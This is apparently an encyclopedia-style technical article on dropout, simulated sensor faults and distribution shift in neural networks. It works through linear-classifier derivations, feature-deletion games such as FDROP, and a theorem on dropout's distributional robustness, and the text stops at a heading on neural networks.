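# Simulated dropout during training and robustness to distribution shift in neural networks

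## Dropout, simulated faults and distribution shift

Dropout trains a neural network with a random selection of its inputs or internal units set to zero at each step. At test time the network runs with all of them. Engineers have extended the idea to larger and rougher kinds of damage, such as silencing a whole sensor or flipping bits in a simulated chip. Training of this kind prepares a network to work with parts missing, and it might also prepare it for distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it later has to handle. Fog on the lens is one example, and drawings in place of photographs are another. Despite dropout's popularity, researchers have not settled which kinds of distribution shift simulated damage helps with, if any.

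### How dropout works

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, applies a simple function, and passes the result, its activation, to the layer above. To train the network, the program repeatedly feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Dropout adds a few operations to this loop. The drop rate, q, is the probability that dropout sets a given unit's activation to zero.

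1. For each training example, draw a mask: a random string of zeros and ones, one entry per unit. Each entry is zero with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Multiply the activations by the mask, so that the masked units become zero.
3. Divide the surviving activations by 1 − q.
4. Compute the output and the error from what remains, and update the weights.
5. Draw a fresh mask for the next example. Once training is over, stop masking and stop dividing.

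The division keeps the average where it was. An activation h turns into 0 with probability q and into h/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is

q × 0 + (1 − q) × h/(1 − q) = h.

Without the division, at q = 0.5, the next layer would receive sums about twice as large at test time as in training. The *Dropout* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with q = 0.5 and eight activations running from 8 to 15. In one random draw, 8, 10, 11 and 15 survive and double to 16, 20, 22 and 30, while the other four become zero. The total falls from 92 to 88 in this draw, but over many draws it averages 92.

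The spread does not average out. Dropout multiplies each activation by a random factor, and the variance of that factor is q/(1 − q): 0.25 at q = 0.2, 1 at q = 0.5, and 9 at q = 0.9. (This is also why dropout can clash with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations using statistics gathered during training.)

### What dropout was for

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced the method in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), and Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described it in full in *Dropout* (2014). Their version scaled down the weights at test time, by half when q = 0.5, instead of rescaling the surviving activations during training. The two versions are equivalent once one adjusts the learning rate and initial weights.

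Hinton and colleagues wanted to prevent overfitting. A large network trained on limited data learns accidental regularities that exist only in its training set, and it then does badly on new data, even from the same source. They attributed this to co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with several particular other units. Randomly removing units breaks up these combinations because the set of units present keeps changing. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropping half the hidden units and capping the size of the weights reduced this to about 130 errors, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

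None of these results concern shift, since the test digits are the same sort as the training digits. Srivastava and colleagues also varied the amount of training data on MNIST. Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 images, and with more data the gain grew and then declined. This pattern is as expected of a remedy for overfitting and isn't evidence about shift in either direction. Their paper comes closest to discussing shift in an analogy. One big conspiracy of fifty people can work if nothing changes and there is time to rehearse, but ten conspiracies of five are more likely to succeed when conditions keep changing. The analogy is a good one, but the experiments don't test it because they use standard test sets.

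### What else can be removed or damaged

Dropout can mask inputs as well as hidden units. The masked inputs can be single features, like the pixels above, or whole sensors. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) trained detectors of earthquakes and machine faults on eight-channel recordings, zeroing each channel with probability 0.2 but always keeping at least one. He did not rescale the surviving channels, so a training window with a zeroed channel looks just like a test window with a dead sensor. Masking an entire type of input, such as all images or all text, is called modality dropout. In an early example, *ModDrop*, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) randomly dropped separate channels while training a gesture recogniser, so that it would still give meaningful predictions with one or several signals missing.

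Engineers can also zero individual weights, which removes connections but leaves the units in place. In fault injection, they simulate failures of a physical chip, such as flipped bits in the stored weights or wrong activations, while the network trains or runs.

Ordinary dropout simulates the loss of hidden units, which, unlike sensor failure, cannot happen after deployment in software running on a healthy computer. If dropout helps a network handle some real change in the data, it must therefore do so indirectly.

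### Four kinds of shift

The simplest kind of shift is a missing input. For example, if mud covers a car's rear camera, one of the six images its driving software expects will be black.

A corruption changes the input but not its correct label. For example, a photograph of a dog taken through fog is still a photograph of a dog. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe corruptions as low-level distortions of colour, texture or geometry that don't change the picture's meaning. The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, which applies such distortions to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it to measure robustness to common corruptions rather than to the worst-case changes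 an attacker would choose.

A new domain is a larger shift. For example, a model trained to recognise horses in photographs might have to recognise them in pencil sketches, which have no colour, shading or background, only the outline.

The last kind involves a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not afterwards. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a classifier can do very well by detecting grass, but it will then misclassify an empty meadow or a cow on a beach, even when the picture is sharp and complete. Dropout fits this case awkwardly because setting a feature to zero imitates its absence, while the grass in the empty meadow is present and suggests the wrong label.

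These categories overlap. For example, a broken microphone that returns static instead of silence could count as either a missing input or a corruption.

### Accuracy, AUC and decibels

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model labels correctly, so a model that makes 110 errors on 10,000 digits has an accuracy of 98.9 per cent. In-distribution accuracy is measured on held-out data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on shifted data. Random guessing would be 10 per cent accurate with ten digits and 6.25 per cent accurate with sixteen kinds of object.

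Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. About 80 per cent of the machine-vibration windows in Kurosawa's test data contain the event that the detector is looking for, so a detector that always answers "event" is 80 per cent accurate even though it cannot tell events from background. Kurosawa therefore reports AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. For example, if a detector gives two events scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two stretches of background scores of 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs of an event and a non-event are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a detector that guesses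 or always answers "event" has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector scores non-events above events more often than the reverse.

Signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the signal with the power of the noise on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the signal and noise have equal power, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the signal. At −2.5 dB the signal-to-noise power ratio is 10^(−0.25), about 0.56, so the noise is nearly 1.8 times as powerful as the signal.

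### Matched and unmatched shift

A shift is matched if training simulated the same kind of damage that occurs at test time, and unmatched otherwise. For a network trained with sensor dropout, a lost sensor is a matched shift and added noise is an unmatched one. The distinction depends on the kind of damage, not its severity. With eight channels and q = 0.2, training windows lose 1.6 channels on average. A test with four dead channels is harsher but still matched, and about 6 per cent of the training windows lose four or more.

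In a matched shift, a network is tested on the same kind of fault or corruption it was trained on. Experiments show that doing well on such a test is little evidence of robustness to other shifts. Mintun and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the test corruptions in advance can apply them to the training images, which makes the problem trivial. Such training can still be very useful when the main concern is a known fault, such as dead sensors.

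Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers from scratch on distorted photographs of sixteen kinds of object. A network trained on one distortion consistently beat human observers on that distortion. On others it usually gained nothing, and sometimes it did worse than a network trained on clean images. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on either one was close to chance on the other, although the two look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise is similar to dropout on input pixels, since both overwrite random pixels with fixed values. Even when networks were trained on eight types of image, leaving out one of the two noises, their accuracy on the missing noise was only around 11 to 14 per cent, against more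 than 70 per cent for a network trained on it directly and about 6 per cent for guessing. These exact figures are specific to the networks of 2018, but *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still uses these distortions and specialised networks to study behaviour on shifted data.

Training on one kind of damage can still help with another if the two are similar enough. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers with 512 different combinations of image alterations and measured how close each combination came to each of fifteen test corruptions, using distances inside a separate trained network. For twelve of the fifteen, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, meaning that error tended to be lower when the training alterations were closer to the test corruption. For example, none of the combinations contained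 motion blur, but overlaying shifted copies of an image produces a similar effect, and networks trained with such geometric alterations did much better on motion-blurred images than networks trained on clean ones. Colour alterations did not help. When the researchers designed new corruptions to be unlike the standard ones, methods designed for robustness lost much of their advantage, though some kept part of it. Test damage can therefore be unmatched to different degrees, and a reported gain on damage that was absent from training is hard to interpret without knowing how different that damage was. This caution still applies, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the data, a dominant direction in work on corruptions.

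Kurosawa's detectors give the clearest example, for dropout itself, of networks that perform almost equally well with dead sensors but very differently under noise. A simple convolutional network and a larger, more elaborate one named CEPHALON were trained with the same sensor dropout. With four of eight channels dead, the simple network has an AUC of 0.986 and CEPHALON has 0.982. Under added noise at −2.5 dB, the simple network falls to 0.572, not far above guessing, while CEPHALON stays at 0.939.

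### Three proposed mechanisms

The simplest proposed explanation for why simulated damage helps is that the network has already trained on inputs with the same failure. If that is the full explanation, the benefit should be limited roughly to the damage simulated in training.

A more hopeful proposal is that dropout produces redundant features. Since any one feature may vanish during training, the network has to base its answer on several, and it can then tolerate losing one for any reason. Kurosawa gives this as the reason dropping channels could help against noise. But it depends on the features failing separately, and ten features that all derive from colour will all disappear in a pencil sketch.

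The third proposal is that noise inside the network stands in for changes at its input. Random zeroing disturbs the activations, perhaps much as an unfamiliar input would, and training makes the output less sensitive to such disturbances. Dive into Deep Learning connects dropout to Bishop's 1995 proof that training with noisy inputs is equivalent to a penalty favouring smooth functions, but presents this link as its own interpretation, not the inventors' reasoning. In a linear model, dropout does amount, on average, to a penalty on large weights.

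There is some evidence against noise as a complete explanation. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) tested a variant of dropout with exactly the same noise but a different training objective. Ordinary dropout trains each masked network to get the answer right by itself, whereas the variant trained only the combined prediction of all possible masked networks to be right. The variant showed no discernible gain over training without dropout, which suggests that random zeroing achieves little unless each masked network has to predict correctly by itself. They measured this on ordinary test data, so whether the same holds under distribution shift remains open.

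## Deleting features from linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, one can work out the effect of dropout by hand. The classifier multiplies each input feature x_j by a weight w_j, adds up the products, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. One way to choose the weights is to minimise the squared loss, (y − Σ w_j x_j)², averaged over the training examples, where y is the correct label. This loss is slightly odd for classification, since it penalises a total of 3 when the label is +1, even though the example is correctly classified, but it makes the algebra exact.

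### The penalty

Dropout on the inputs replaces each feature x_j with a random variable x̃_j, which has mean x_j and variance q/(1 − q) × x_j². Let f be the output on the original example and f̃ the output on the example after dropout. We can then derive the average loss over all masks in two steps.

1. The average of f̃ is f, so the average of (y − f̃)² is (y − f)² plus the variance of f̃.
2. The mask entries are independent, so the variance of f̃ is the sum of the variances of its terms w_j x̃_j, and each of those is q/(1 − q) × w_j² x_j².

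For one example, then,

average loss = (y − Σ w_j x_j)² + q/(1 − q) × Σ w_j² x_j².

The first part is the loss without dropout. The second part is a penalty, and it doesn't involve the label at all. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, derive a more general version that also covers other kinds of random damage. (Their formula for the best weights prints the factor as q(1 − q), but the variances they list give q/(1 − q). At q = 0.9 the factor is 9, not 0.09.)

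The penalty spreads weight across features because it squares each feature's contribution, w_j x_j, before adding. At q = 0.5, a single contribution of 1 gives a penalty of 1. Two contributions of 1/2 produce the same output with a penalty of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and ten contributions of 1/10 reduce the penalty to 1/10. So if several features carry the same information, using all of them a little gives a smaller penalty than relying on one. If only one feature carries the information, the penalty can only shrink its weight.

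### Two copies of the label

Take two features that both equal the label in every training example, and let q = 0.5, so that q/(1 − q) = 1. The average loss is

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂².

Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives w₁ = 1 − w₁ − w₂, and the same holds for w₂ by symmetry, so both weights are 1/3.

Without dropout, the weights (1, 0) would fit perfectly, as would any other pair that adds up to 1. With dropout, the weights (1, 0) give an output of 2y when the first feature survives, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. Both outputs miss the label by 1, so the average loss is 1. If both weights are 1/3, the output is 4y/3 when both features survive, 2y/3 when one does and 0 when neither does. The squared errors over the four equally likely masks are 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 1, so the average loss is 1/3.

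If the first feature is deleted at test time, the classifier with weights (1, 0) outputs 0, which does not indicate either class. The dropout-trained classifier's output falls from 2y/3 to y/3 but keeps the correct sign. More generally, if there are k copies of the label and each is deleted independently with probability p, a classifier with equal weights fails only when all k are deleted, which happens with probability p^k. With ten copies and p = 0.5, it fails about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a classifier that uses a single copy.

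Noise of the following kind did not occur in training, so this unmatched shift is a better test of whether the benefit extends beyond deleted features. Suppose each feature has an independent random error with variance σ². The output of the dropout-trained classifier is 2y/3 plus one third of each error, which gives a signal power of 4/9 and a noise power of 2σ²/9. The ratio of signal power to noise power is therefore 2/σ², twice the 1/σ² of the classifier with weights (1, 0), because the weight is spread across both features. If the errors follow a normal distribution with σ = 1, spreading the weight reduces the share of wrong answers from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent.

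But if both features have the same error, the output is 2y/3 plus two thirds of that error, and the ratio is again 1/σ², with no gain. When the errors have correlation ρ, k equally weighted features improve the ratio by a factor of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Eight features with independent errors give a factor of 8, but at ρ = 0.5 the factor stays below 2 however many features are used.

Training without dropout doesn't necessarily lead to (1, 0). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent (the usual step-by-step training) always moves them by the same amount, because the two features are identical, and it stops at (1/2, 1/2). That classifier still works after the deletion and averages out the noise exactly as well as the one with weights of 1/3. Dropout rules out (1, 0), but in this example ordinary training would probably have avoided it anyway.

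L2 regularisation, or weight decay, adds a penalty equal to a constant times Σ w_j². When every feature is +1 or −1, this is the same as the dropout penalty. The two differ when features have different scales. If one sensor reports the label as ±1 and another reports it as ±10, each still contributes 1/3 to the output under the dropout penalty at q = 0.5. Under an L2 penalty with a constant of 1, the contributions are about 0.01 and 0.98, because the sensor with the large readings needs only a small weight. Gradient descent from zero without any penalty gives a similarly uneven split. Dropout therefore gives some protection here, although rescaling the features to a common size beforehand would do the same. Van der Maaten and colleagues consider this dependence on scale potentially useful for data such as word counts, where some features are naturally much larger than others.

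### When the extra features are spurious

Spreading the weight is only a good idea if the features that receive it stay trustworthy. Take three features that all equal the label in training, one of them reliable and two of them spurious. With q = 0.5, the same calculation gives weights of 1/4 each. If one spurious feature flips its sign at test time, the output is y/4 and the answer is still right. If both flip, the output is

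−y/4 − y/4 + y/4 = −y/4,

and the answer is wrong. A classifier that used only the reliable feature would still be right.

The three features are identical in the training data, so no method could identify the reliable one from those data, and gradient descent from zero without dropout would also have spread the weight equally. A small change to the example makes the harm specific to dropout. Suppose the reliable feature still always equals the label, but each spurious feature equals it in only 90 per cent of training examples, with independent mistakes. The reliable feature can now be identified from the data, and minimising squared loss without dropout gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0. With dropout at q = 0.5, the weights are 0.34 for the reliable feature and 0.20 for each spurious one, so the two spurious features together outweigh the reliable one, 0.40 to 0.34.

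On data like the training data, this causes few errors, since the two spurious features are wrong together only 1 per cent of the time. But if the correlation reverses after deployment, so that each spurious feature is wrong 90 per cent of the time, the dropout-trained classifier is wrong whenever both are, which is 81 per cent of the time. The classifier trained without dropout still makes no mistakes. In this example, the two spurious features together outweigh the reliable one only when the drop rate q is above 0.375.

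Dropout makes the classifier rely more on the spurious features, even when the reliable feature is present, because at q = 0.5 the reliable feature is absent from half of the training inputs and the spurious features are then the best evidence available. This prepares the classifier for losing the reliable feature. Whether the trade-off is good depends on whether a missing feature or a misleading one is more likely after deployment.

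### An opponent who deletes features

Researchers trained linear classifiers to withstand missing features before dropout existed. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) were concerned with features such as dead camera pixels and words like "hurricane" that identify spam for a few weeks and then stop appearing in it. To avoid assuming that features disappear at random, they set the problem up as a game. The designer picks the weights, then an opponent who knows them sets to zero the K features of each example whose removal most harms classification.

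Their classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which uses the hinge loss instead of the squared loss. The hinge loss is zero when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise it is 1 − y × output. The opponent's best move is easy to find. Feature j adds y w_j x_j to the support for the right answer, so the opponent deletes the K features for which this number is largest. If those K numbers add up to s, the worst-case loss is

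max(0, 1 − y Σ w_j x_j + s).

The designer chooses the weights to minimise half the sum of their squares plus a constant C times the sum of the worst-case losses on the training examples.

The awkward part is s, because the best set of K features changes as the weights change, and there are far too many sets to list. Globerson and Roweis get round this with linear-programming duality. The sum of the K largest contributions equals the smallest possible value of

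K z + Σ v_j, where every v_j ≥ 0 and z + v_j ≥ y w_j x_j.

For instance, if the contributions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and K = 2, then z = 0.3 and v₁ = 0.2 give 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which equals 0.5 + 0.3. Finding the worst deletion thus becomes a search for small values of z and v_j, which can be done together with the search for good weights. The whole problem is a quadratic program, meaning a squared objective with linear constraints, for which efficient solvers exist. It is still much larger than an ordinary SVM problem, because the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features, not with their sum. In 2006, the practical limit was around a thousand examples and a thousand features.

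In the example with two copies of the label and K = 1, the opponent deletes the feature with the larger weight, so only the smaller weight counts. The weights (1, 0) are therefore useless. For the worst-case loss to be zero, each feature must be sufficient by itself, so both weights must be at least 1. Dropout also gave equal weights, but smaller ones. The game shares dropout's weakness with spurious features. With three copies and K = 1, a large C gives weights of 1/2 each, and the classifier is wrong when both spurious features flip.

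Globerson and Roweis tested their method, FDROP, on twelve pairs of MNIST digits that an ordinary SVM had trouble separating, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5. They trained on only 50 intact images per digit, then deleted between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels in the test images. FDROP lost less accuracy than the ordinary SVM as the number of deleted pixels rose. The game is severe. In pictures of the opponent's choices, removing 50 well-chosen pixels makes a 5 look something like a 3, and a 9 something like a 7.

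The experimenters deleted test pixels at random, however, which does much less damage per pixel than an adversary's choices would. They chose K separately for each pair of digits and each deletion level, using 200 held-out images with the same number of deleted pixels. The best K was well below the number of missing pixels. For 4 against 7 with 50 deleted pixels, performance improved only up to K = 25. In practice, then, K controlled how cautious the classifier was, and the experimenters set it knowing how many pixels would be deleted from the test images.

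The spam results are more relevant to distribution shift but harder to interpret. On SpamBase, a public set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, FDROP beat the SVM even when no features were missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that either the emails changed over time or the SVM overfitted its 50 training emails. The experiment can't show whether FDROP handled a natural shift better or just reduced overfitting. On a second set of 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, FDROP was ahead until about 20 of the 185 terms were missing. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always predicting the more common class. Neither test includes a spammer who responds to the filter, for example by adding innocent words, although such spammers were part of the reason for considering opponents.

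Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, objected to FDROP's L2 penalty because it can leave most of the weight on a single strong feature. For example, a feature that equals the label will dominate others that are merely good predictors. They preferred to cap the size of each weight, which forces the classifier to use many features. They also let the designer give each feature an importance value and limit the total value that the opponent may delete, so deleting a crucial feature uses up more of the limit than deleting a trivial one.

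Their objection applies to dropout too. If one feature always equals the label and another equals it 80 per cent of the time, the dropout weights at q = 0.5 are 0.45 and 0.16. Raising q makes the weights more even, but as q approaches 1 their ratio approaches only 1 to 0.6, where 0.6 is the weaker feature's correlation with the label. Dropout spreads weight according to how well each feature predicts the label by itself, whereas a cap can push the weights closer to equality. Neither helps if the remaining features don't predict the label, and Dekel and colleagues call redundancy a necessary prerequisite for their approach.

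### Averaging over random deletions

An opponent who always finds the worst pixels to delete is rare outside spam and security, and a sensor can break whether or not its reading matters most. Van der Maaten and colleagues therefore went back to random deletion and minimised the average loss instead of the worst-case loss. Their method, marginalized corrupted features, applies dropout to the inputs but computes the average over all masks with a formula, like the penalty at the start of this section, instead of drawing masks one at a time. Training on infinitely many damaged copies of each example then takes time proportional to the number of original examples.

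How neat the formula is depends on the loss. For the squared loss it is the penalty above, and the best weights come from solving one set of linear equations. For the exponential loss, exp(−y × output), the average is a product with one factor per feature,

q + (1 − q) × exp(−y w_j x_j/(1 − q)),

because the exponential of a sum is a product and the mask entries are independent. For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × output)), there is no exact formula, so van der Maaten and colleagues minimise an upper bound that contains the same product.

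They tested deletion on MNIST, this time with all ten digits and all 60,000 training images. As the share of deleted test pixels rose, their classifiers remained much more accurate than standard ones with the same loss. The paper plots the error rates as curves and gives figures for only one point. With half the pixels deleted, performance improved by 40 per cent for the squared loss, 47 per cent for the exponential loss and 60 per cent for the logistic loss, presumably as relative reductions in error. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the standard classifiers also had a regularisation penalty tuned on images with the same share of missing pixels, though this evidently wasn't enough to make them as robust.

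Van der Maaten and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy, and in particular to dropout's remedy for "weight undertraining". In ordinary training, a strong feature can explain the label so well that the weaker ones never get useful weights. Dropout prevents this by the same process that gave the spurious features their 0.20 in the example above, but on digits with blank pixels the weaker features are not spurious.

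With the logistic loss, random deletion also beat FDROP at every deletion level. With the squared and exponential losses, it did so only when many pixels were missing. The paper concludes that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst. This is plausible, but the comparison changes both the deletion method and the loss, since FDROP uses the hinge loss and the classifiers trained with random deletion do not. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015) provide the missing comparison in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* by applying dropout to the hinge loss.

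The hinge loss has a kink where it reaches zero, which makes its average over masks hard to compute. Chen and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that they minimise in rounds. Each round solves a squared-loss problem with dropout, so the penalty q/(1 − q) × w_j² x_j² reappears, with a different importance for each training example. The importance is inversely proportional to the typical distance between the example's output under dropout and the target that the hinge loss sets. After solving for the weights, the program recalculates the importances for the next round.

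On the same MNIST test, the dropout-trained SVM consistently beat both the ordinary SVM and FDROP once more than 10 per cent of the pixels were missing. Since all three use the hinge loss, this is better evidence that random deletion is the right thing to train on when test pixels disappear at random. The dropout-trained SVM also did better than the earlier method with the logistic loss, especially when over half the pixels were missing. Chen and colleagues then added a layer of hidden units, turning the linear classifier into a small neural network. The network made far fewer errors than the linear classifier, and dropout consistently reduced them further when more than 20 per cent of the pixels were missing. Here too the results are curves without printed error rates, so one can't say exactly how much accuracy falls with each extra tenth of pixels deleted.

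On MNIST, with plenty of training images, the benefit of dropout depends on pixels actually going missing. The thresholds of 10 and 20 per cent are evidence of this, because a generally better digit classifier would be expected to gain consistently on nearly intact images as well. Dropout can reduce error on intact test data from other datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reduced the SVM's error from 32.2 to 29.1 per cent at q = 0.2. Van der Maaten and colleagues cut errors on Amazon reviews by up to 22 per cent, with the best results at drop rates of 0.8 or 0.9.

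All of these deletion experiments test a matched shift. The amount of damage matches as well as the kind, because all three groups tuned their settings on held-out images with the same amount of deletion as the test images. A designer who knows how often a sensor fails could do the same. The results provide little evidence of how the classifiers would handle a camera that brightens pixels instead of blanking them. Deleting pixels from a white digit on a black background only removes parts of the stroke, and none of the three groups tried adding stray marks or noise to the digits.

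The ranking of random and worst-case training also depends on the test. Deleting features at random during testing favours random deletion in training, and an opponent who chose the pixels might well reverse the ranking. FDROP was also not the strongest worst-case method available for the comparison, since Dekel and colleagues had reported clearly better results than FDROP with their capped weights. The two approaches are closer in theory than they appear in these experiments, because a minimax theorem for random multiplicative noise relates dropout itself to a game against an opponent.

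Van der Maaten and colleagues suggest that their method should also suit shifts between domains, because a designer could choose random damage that makes the training data resemble the new data. They leave this for future work. Choosing the damage this way would let training match a wider range of shifts, but the designer would still need to know the shift or estimate it from the new data.

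## What has been proved about dropout and shifted data

Van der Maaten and colleagues assumed that features are deleted at random, not by an opponent, because they thought worst-case damage very unlikely in practice. For a large class of linear models, though, training on random deletions also protects against the worst case, provided the opponent has less freedom than Globerson and Roweis allowed. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, with a theorem they first circulated in 2020. "Distributionally robust" means that the weights do as well as possible against the worst data distribution in some specified set. The theorem's relevance to shift therefore depends on which distributions are in the set.

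### The game

The theorem describes a game between a statistician, who picks the weights, and an opponent that statisticians traditionally call nature, which picks a distribution of noise. They choose simultaneously. The statistician wants the average loss to be low and nature wants it to be high. Nature multiplies each feature x_j by a random number r_j and leaves the label alone, under three restrictions:

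- The multipliers are independent of each other, of the features and of the label.
- Each multiplier has a mean of 1.
- Each multiplier lies between 0 and 1/(1 − q).

The upper limit is 1.25 at q = 0.2, 2 at q = 0.5 and 10 at q = 0.9, so a higher drop rate means a stronger opponent. Each feature can have its own q, which is useful when a machine's sensors differ in reliability.

Independence makes this opponent much weaker than the one in FDROP, who looks at each image before choosing which pixels to delete. It also rules out the setting of *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020), where the people being classified can selectively withhold their own features.

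The statistician has to use a generalised linear model. Such a model computes a weighted sum of the features, s = Σ w_j x_j, and derives from it a probability for each possible outcome. Linear regression, logistic regression and Poisson regression (for counts) are all examples. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Apart from terms that don't involve the weights, it is proportional to

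Ψ(s) − y s,

where Ψ(s) is s²/2 for linear regression, log(1 + e^s) for logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, and e^s for Poisson regression. All three functions are convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards, and subtracting the straight line y s doesn't change this. Convexity holds for practically every generalised linear model, so it costs little as an assumption. The theorem also needs the average loss to be finite, which is automatic for a finite set of training examples. It does not need the model to be a correct description of the data.

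Under these conditions, whatever weights the statistician picks, the most damaging permitted noise is exactly dropout, which sets each feature to zero with probability q and otherwise multiplies it by 1/(1 − q). The weights that minimise the dropout loss therefore also minimise the worst-case loss. As a corollary, the average loss on data with any permitted noise is at most the dropout loss on the training set, which the statistician already knows.

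### Why dropout is the worst noise

The core of the proof is short.

1. Fix the weights, one training example and every multiplier except r₁. The sum s then changes in a straight line as r₁ changes, so the loss is a convex function of r₁.
2. Draw a straight line from the loss at r₁ = 0 to the loss at r₁ = 1/(1 − q). A convex curve never rises above such a line between its two ends.
3. The average height of a straight line depends only on the mean of r₁, which is 1. So no permitted noise can produce an average loss above the height of the line at 1.
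4. Noise that takes only the two end values reaches that height, because the curve and the line meet there. For the mean to be 1, the upper value must have probability 1 − q, which leaves q for zero.
5. Do the same for r₂, r₃ and so on. Since the multipliers are independent, replacing one leaves the others as they were, and no replacement lowers the average loss.

For example, in logistic regression with a single feature equal to 1, a weight of 2, a label of 1 and q = 0.5, the loss is 0.127 without noise. It rises to 0.181 if the multiplier is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, to 0.201 if the multiplier is uniform between 0 and 2, and to 0.356 under dropout.

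The steps hold for any weights, so Nature gains nothing from knowing them. The pair of choices is therefore a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. The steps also work for any other convex function of the weighted sum, including the hinge loss that Chen and colleagues used for their support vector machines.

### What "optimal" means here

The two copies of the label from the previous section show what the theorem offers. At q = 0.5, dropout gives weights of 1/3 each, while gradient descent from zero without dropout gives 1/2 each. If each multiplier has variance v, the average squared loss is

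(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + v(w₁² + w₂²).

| Multiplier on each feature | v | Loss, weights of 1/3 | Loss, weights of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.5 or 1.5, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | 0.333 | 0.185 | 0.167 |
| 0 or 2, equally likely (dropout) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Both sets of weights have their highest loss under dropout noise, and the dropout-trained weights have the lower loss of the two there. But the ordinary weights do better whenever v is below 0.4. Training for the worst case raises the loss when the noise is mild, as it does in any game of this sort.

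A bigger problem is that the two classifiers always give the same answers, because their weights differ only by a common factor and their outputs therefore have the same sign. The theorem concerns the average loss, which also depends on the size of the output, so the worst-case loss can improve without any more labels being correct. The guarantee is much less informative for a classifier judged on accuracy than for a model that forecasts a quantity or a probability, where loss matters directly.

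### Damage outside the guarantee

The guarantee doesn't cover a sensor that fails permanently, because its multiplier is always 0 and so has a mean of 0, not 1. With weights of 1/3, permanently losing one of the two features gives a loss of 0.444, above the 0.333 guaranteed by the corollary for permitted noise. Random deletion at the training rate also falls outside the permitted set if the surviving features aren't scaled up at test time, and the loss is then 0.5. Leaving out the rescaling in training too, as Kurosawa did, fixes this for random deletion. The same proof then works for multipliers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 1 − q. It still doesn't cover the permanently failed sensor, because the theorem averages over many possible failures and this is one particular failure.

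Damage that hits several features together, such as a power failure that silences half the sensors, breaks the independence condition. If both copies of the label always share one multiplier, 0 or 2 with equal probability, the loss rises to 0.556. Blanchet and colleagues considered noise with arbitrary correlations and found that the worst noise can then delete whole blocks of features, which they call block dropout. This worst noise depends on the weights, and they suspect that finding the noise and the weights together would take a lot of computation. The problem is easier if the designer knows which features fail together. The original proof still works if each group of features, such as all the readings from one sensor, shares one multiplier and the groups fail independently.

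Multiplicative noise cannot change a feature that is zero, such as a black background pixel in an MNIST digit. For linear regression only, Blanchet and colleagues extend the guarantee to additive noise that has a mean of zero and is independent of the data and across features. The variance of the noise on each feature can be up to q/(1 − q) times that feature's mean square over the training set. The guarantee extends to this noise because it adds the same penalty to the squared loss as dropout does. The additive noise can change a feature in an example where it is zero, but it cannot change a pixel that is black in every training image, because that pixel's mean square is zero.

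This extension covers noise down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB at a drop rate of q = 0.5, but only down to 6 dB at q = 0.2. A linear regression would need a drop rate of about 0.64 to cover −2.5 dB, the level at which Kurosawa's simple network was close to guessing. A much smaller drop rate can still help with heavy noise, but this theorem wouldn't explain why.

The multipliers are never negative and don't depend on the label, so nature can't reverse a correlation either. In the previous section's example with one reliable feature and two spurious ones, the dropout loss in training is 0.34, but the loss is 0.99 once the spurious correlations reverse. The theorem doesn't cover such a shift, though "robust optimal" in a title could easily suggest that it does.

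### Neural networks

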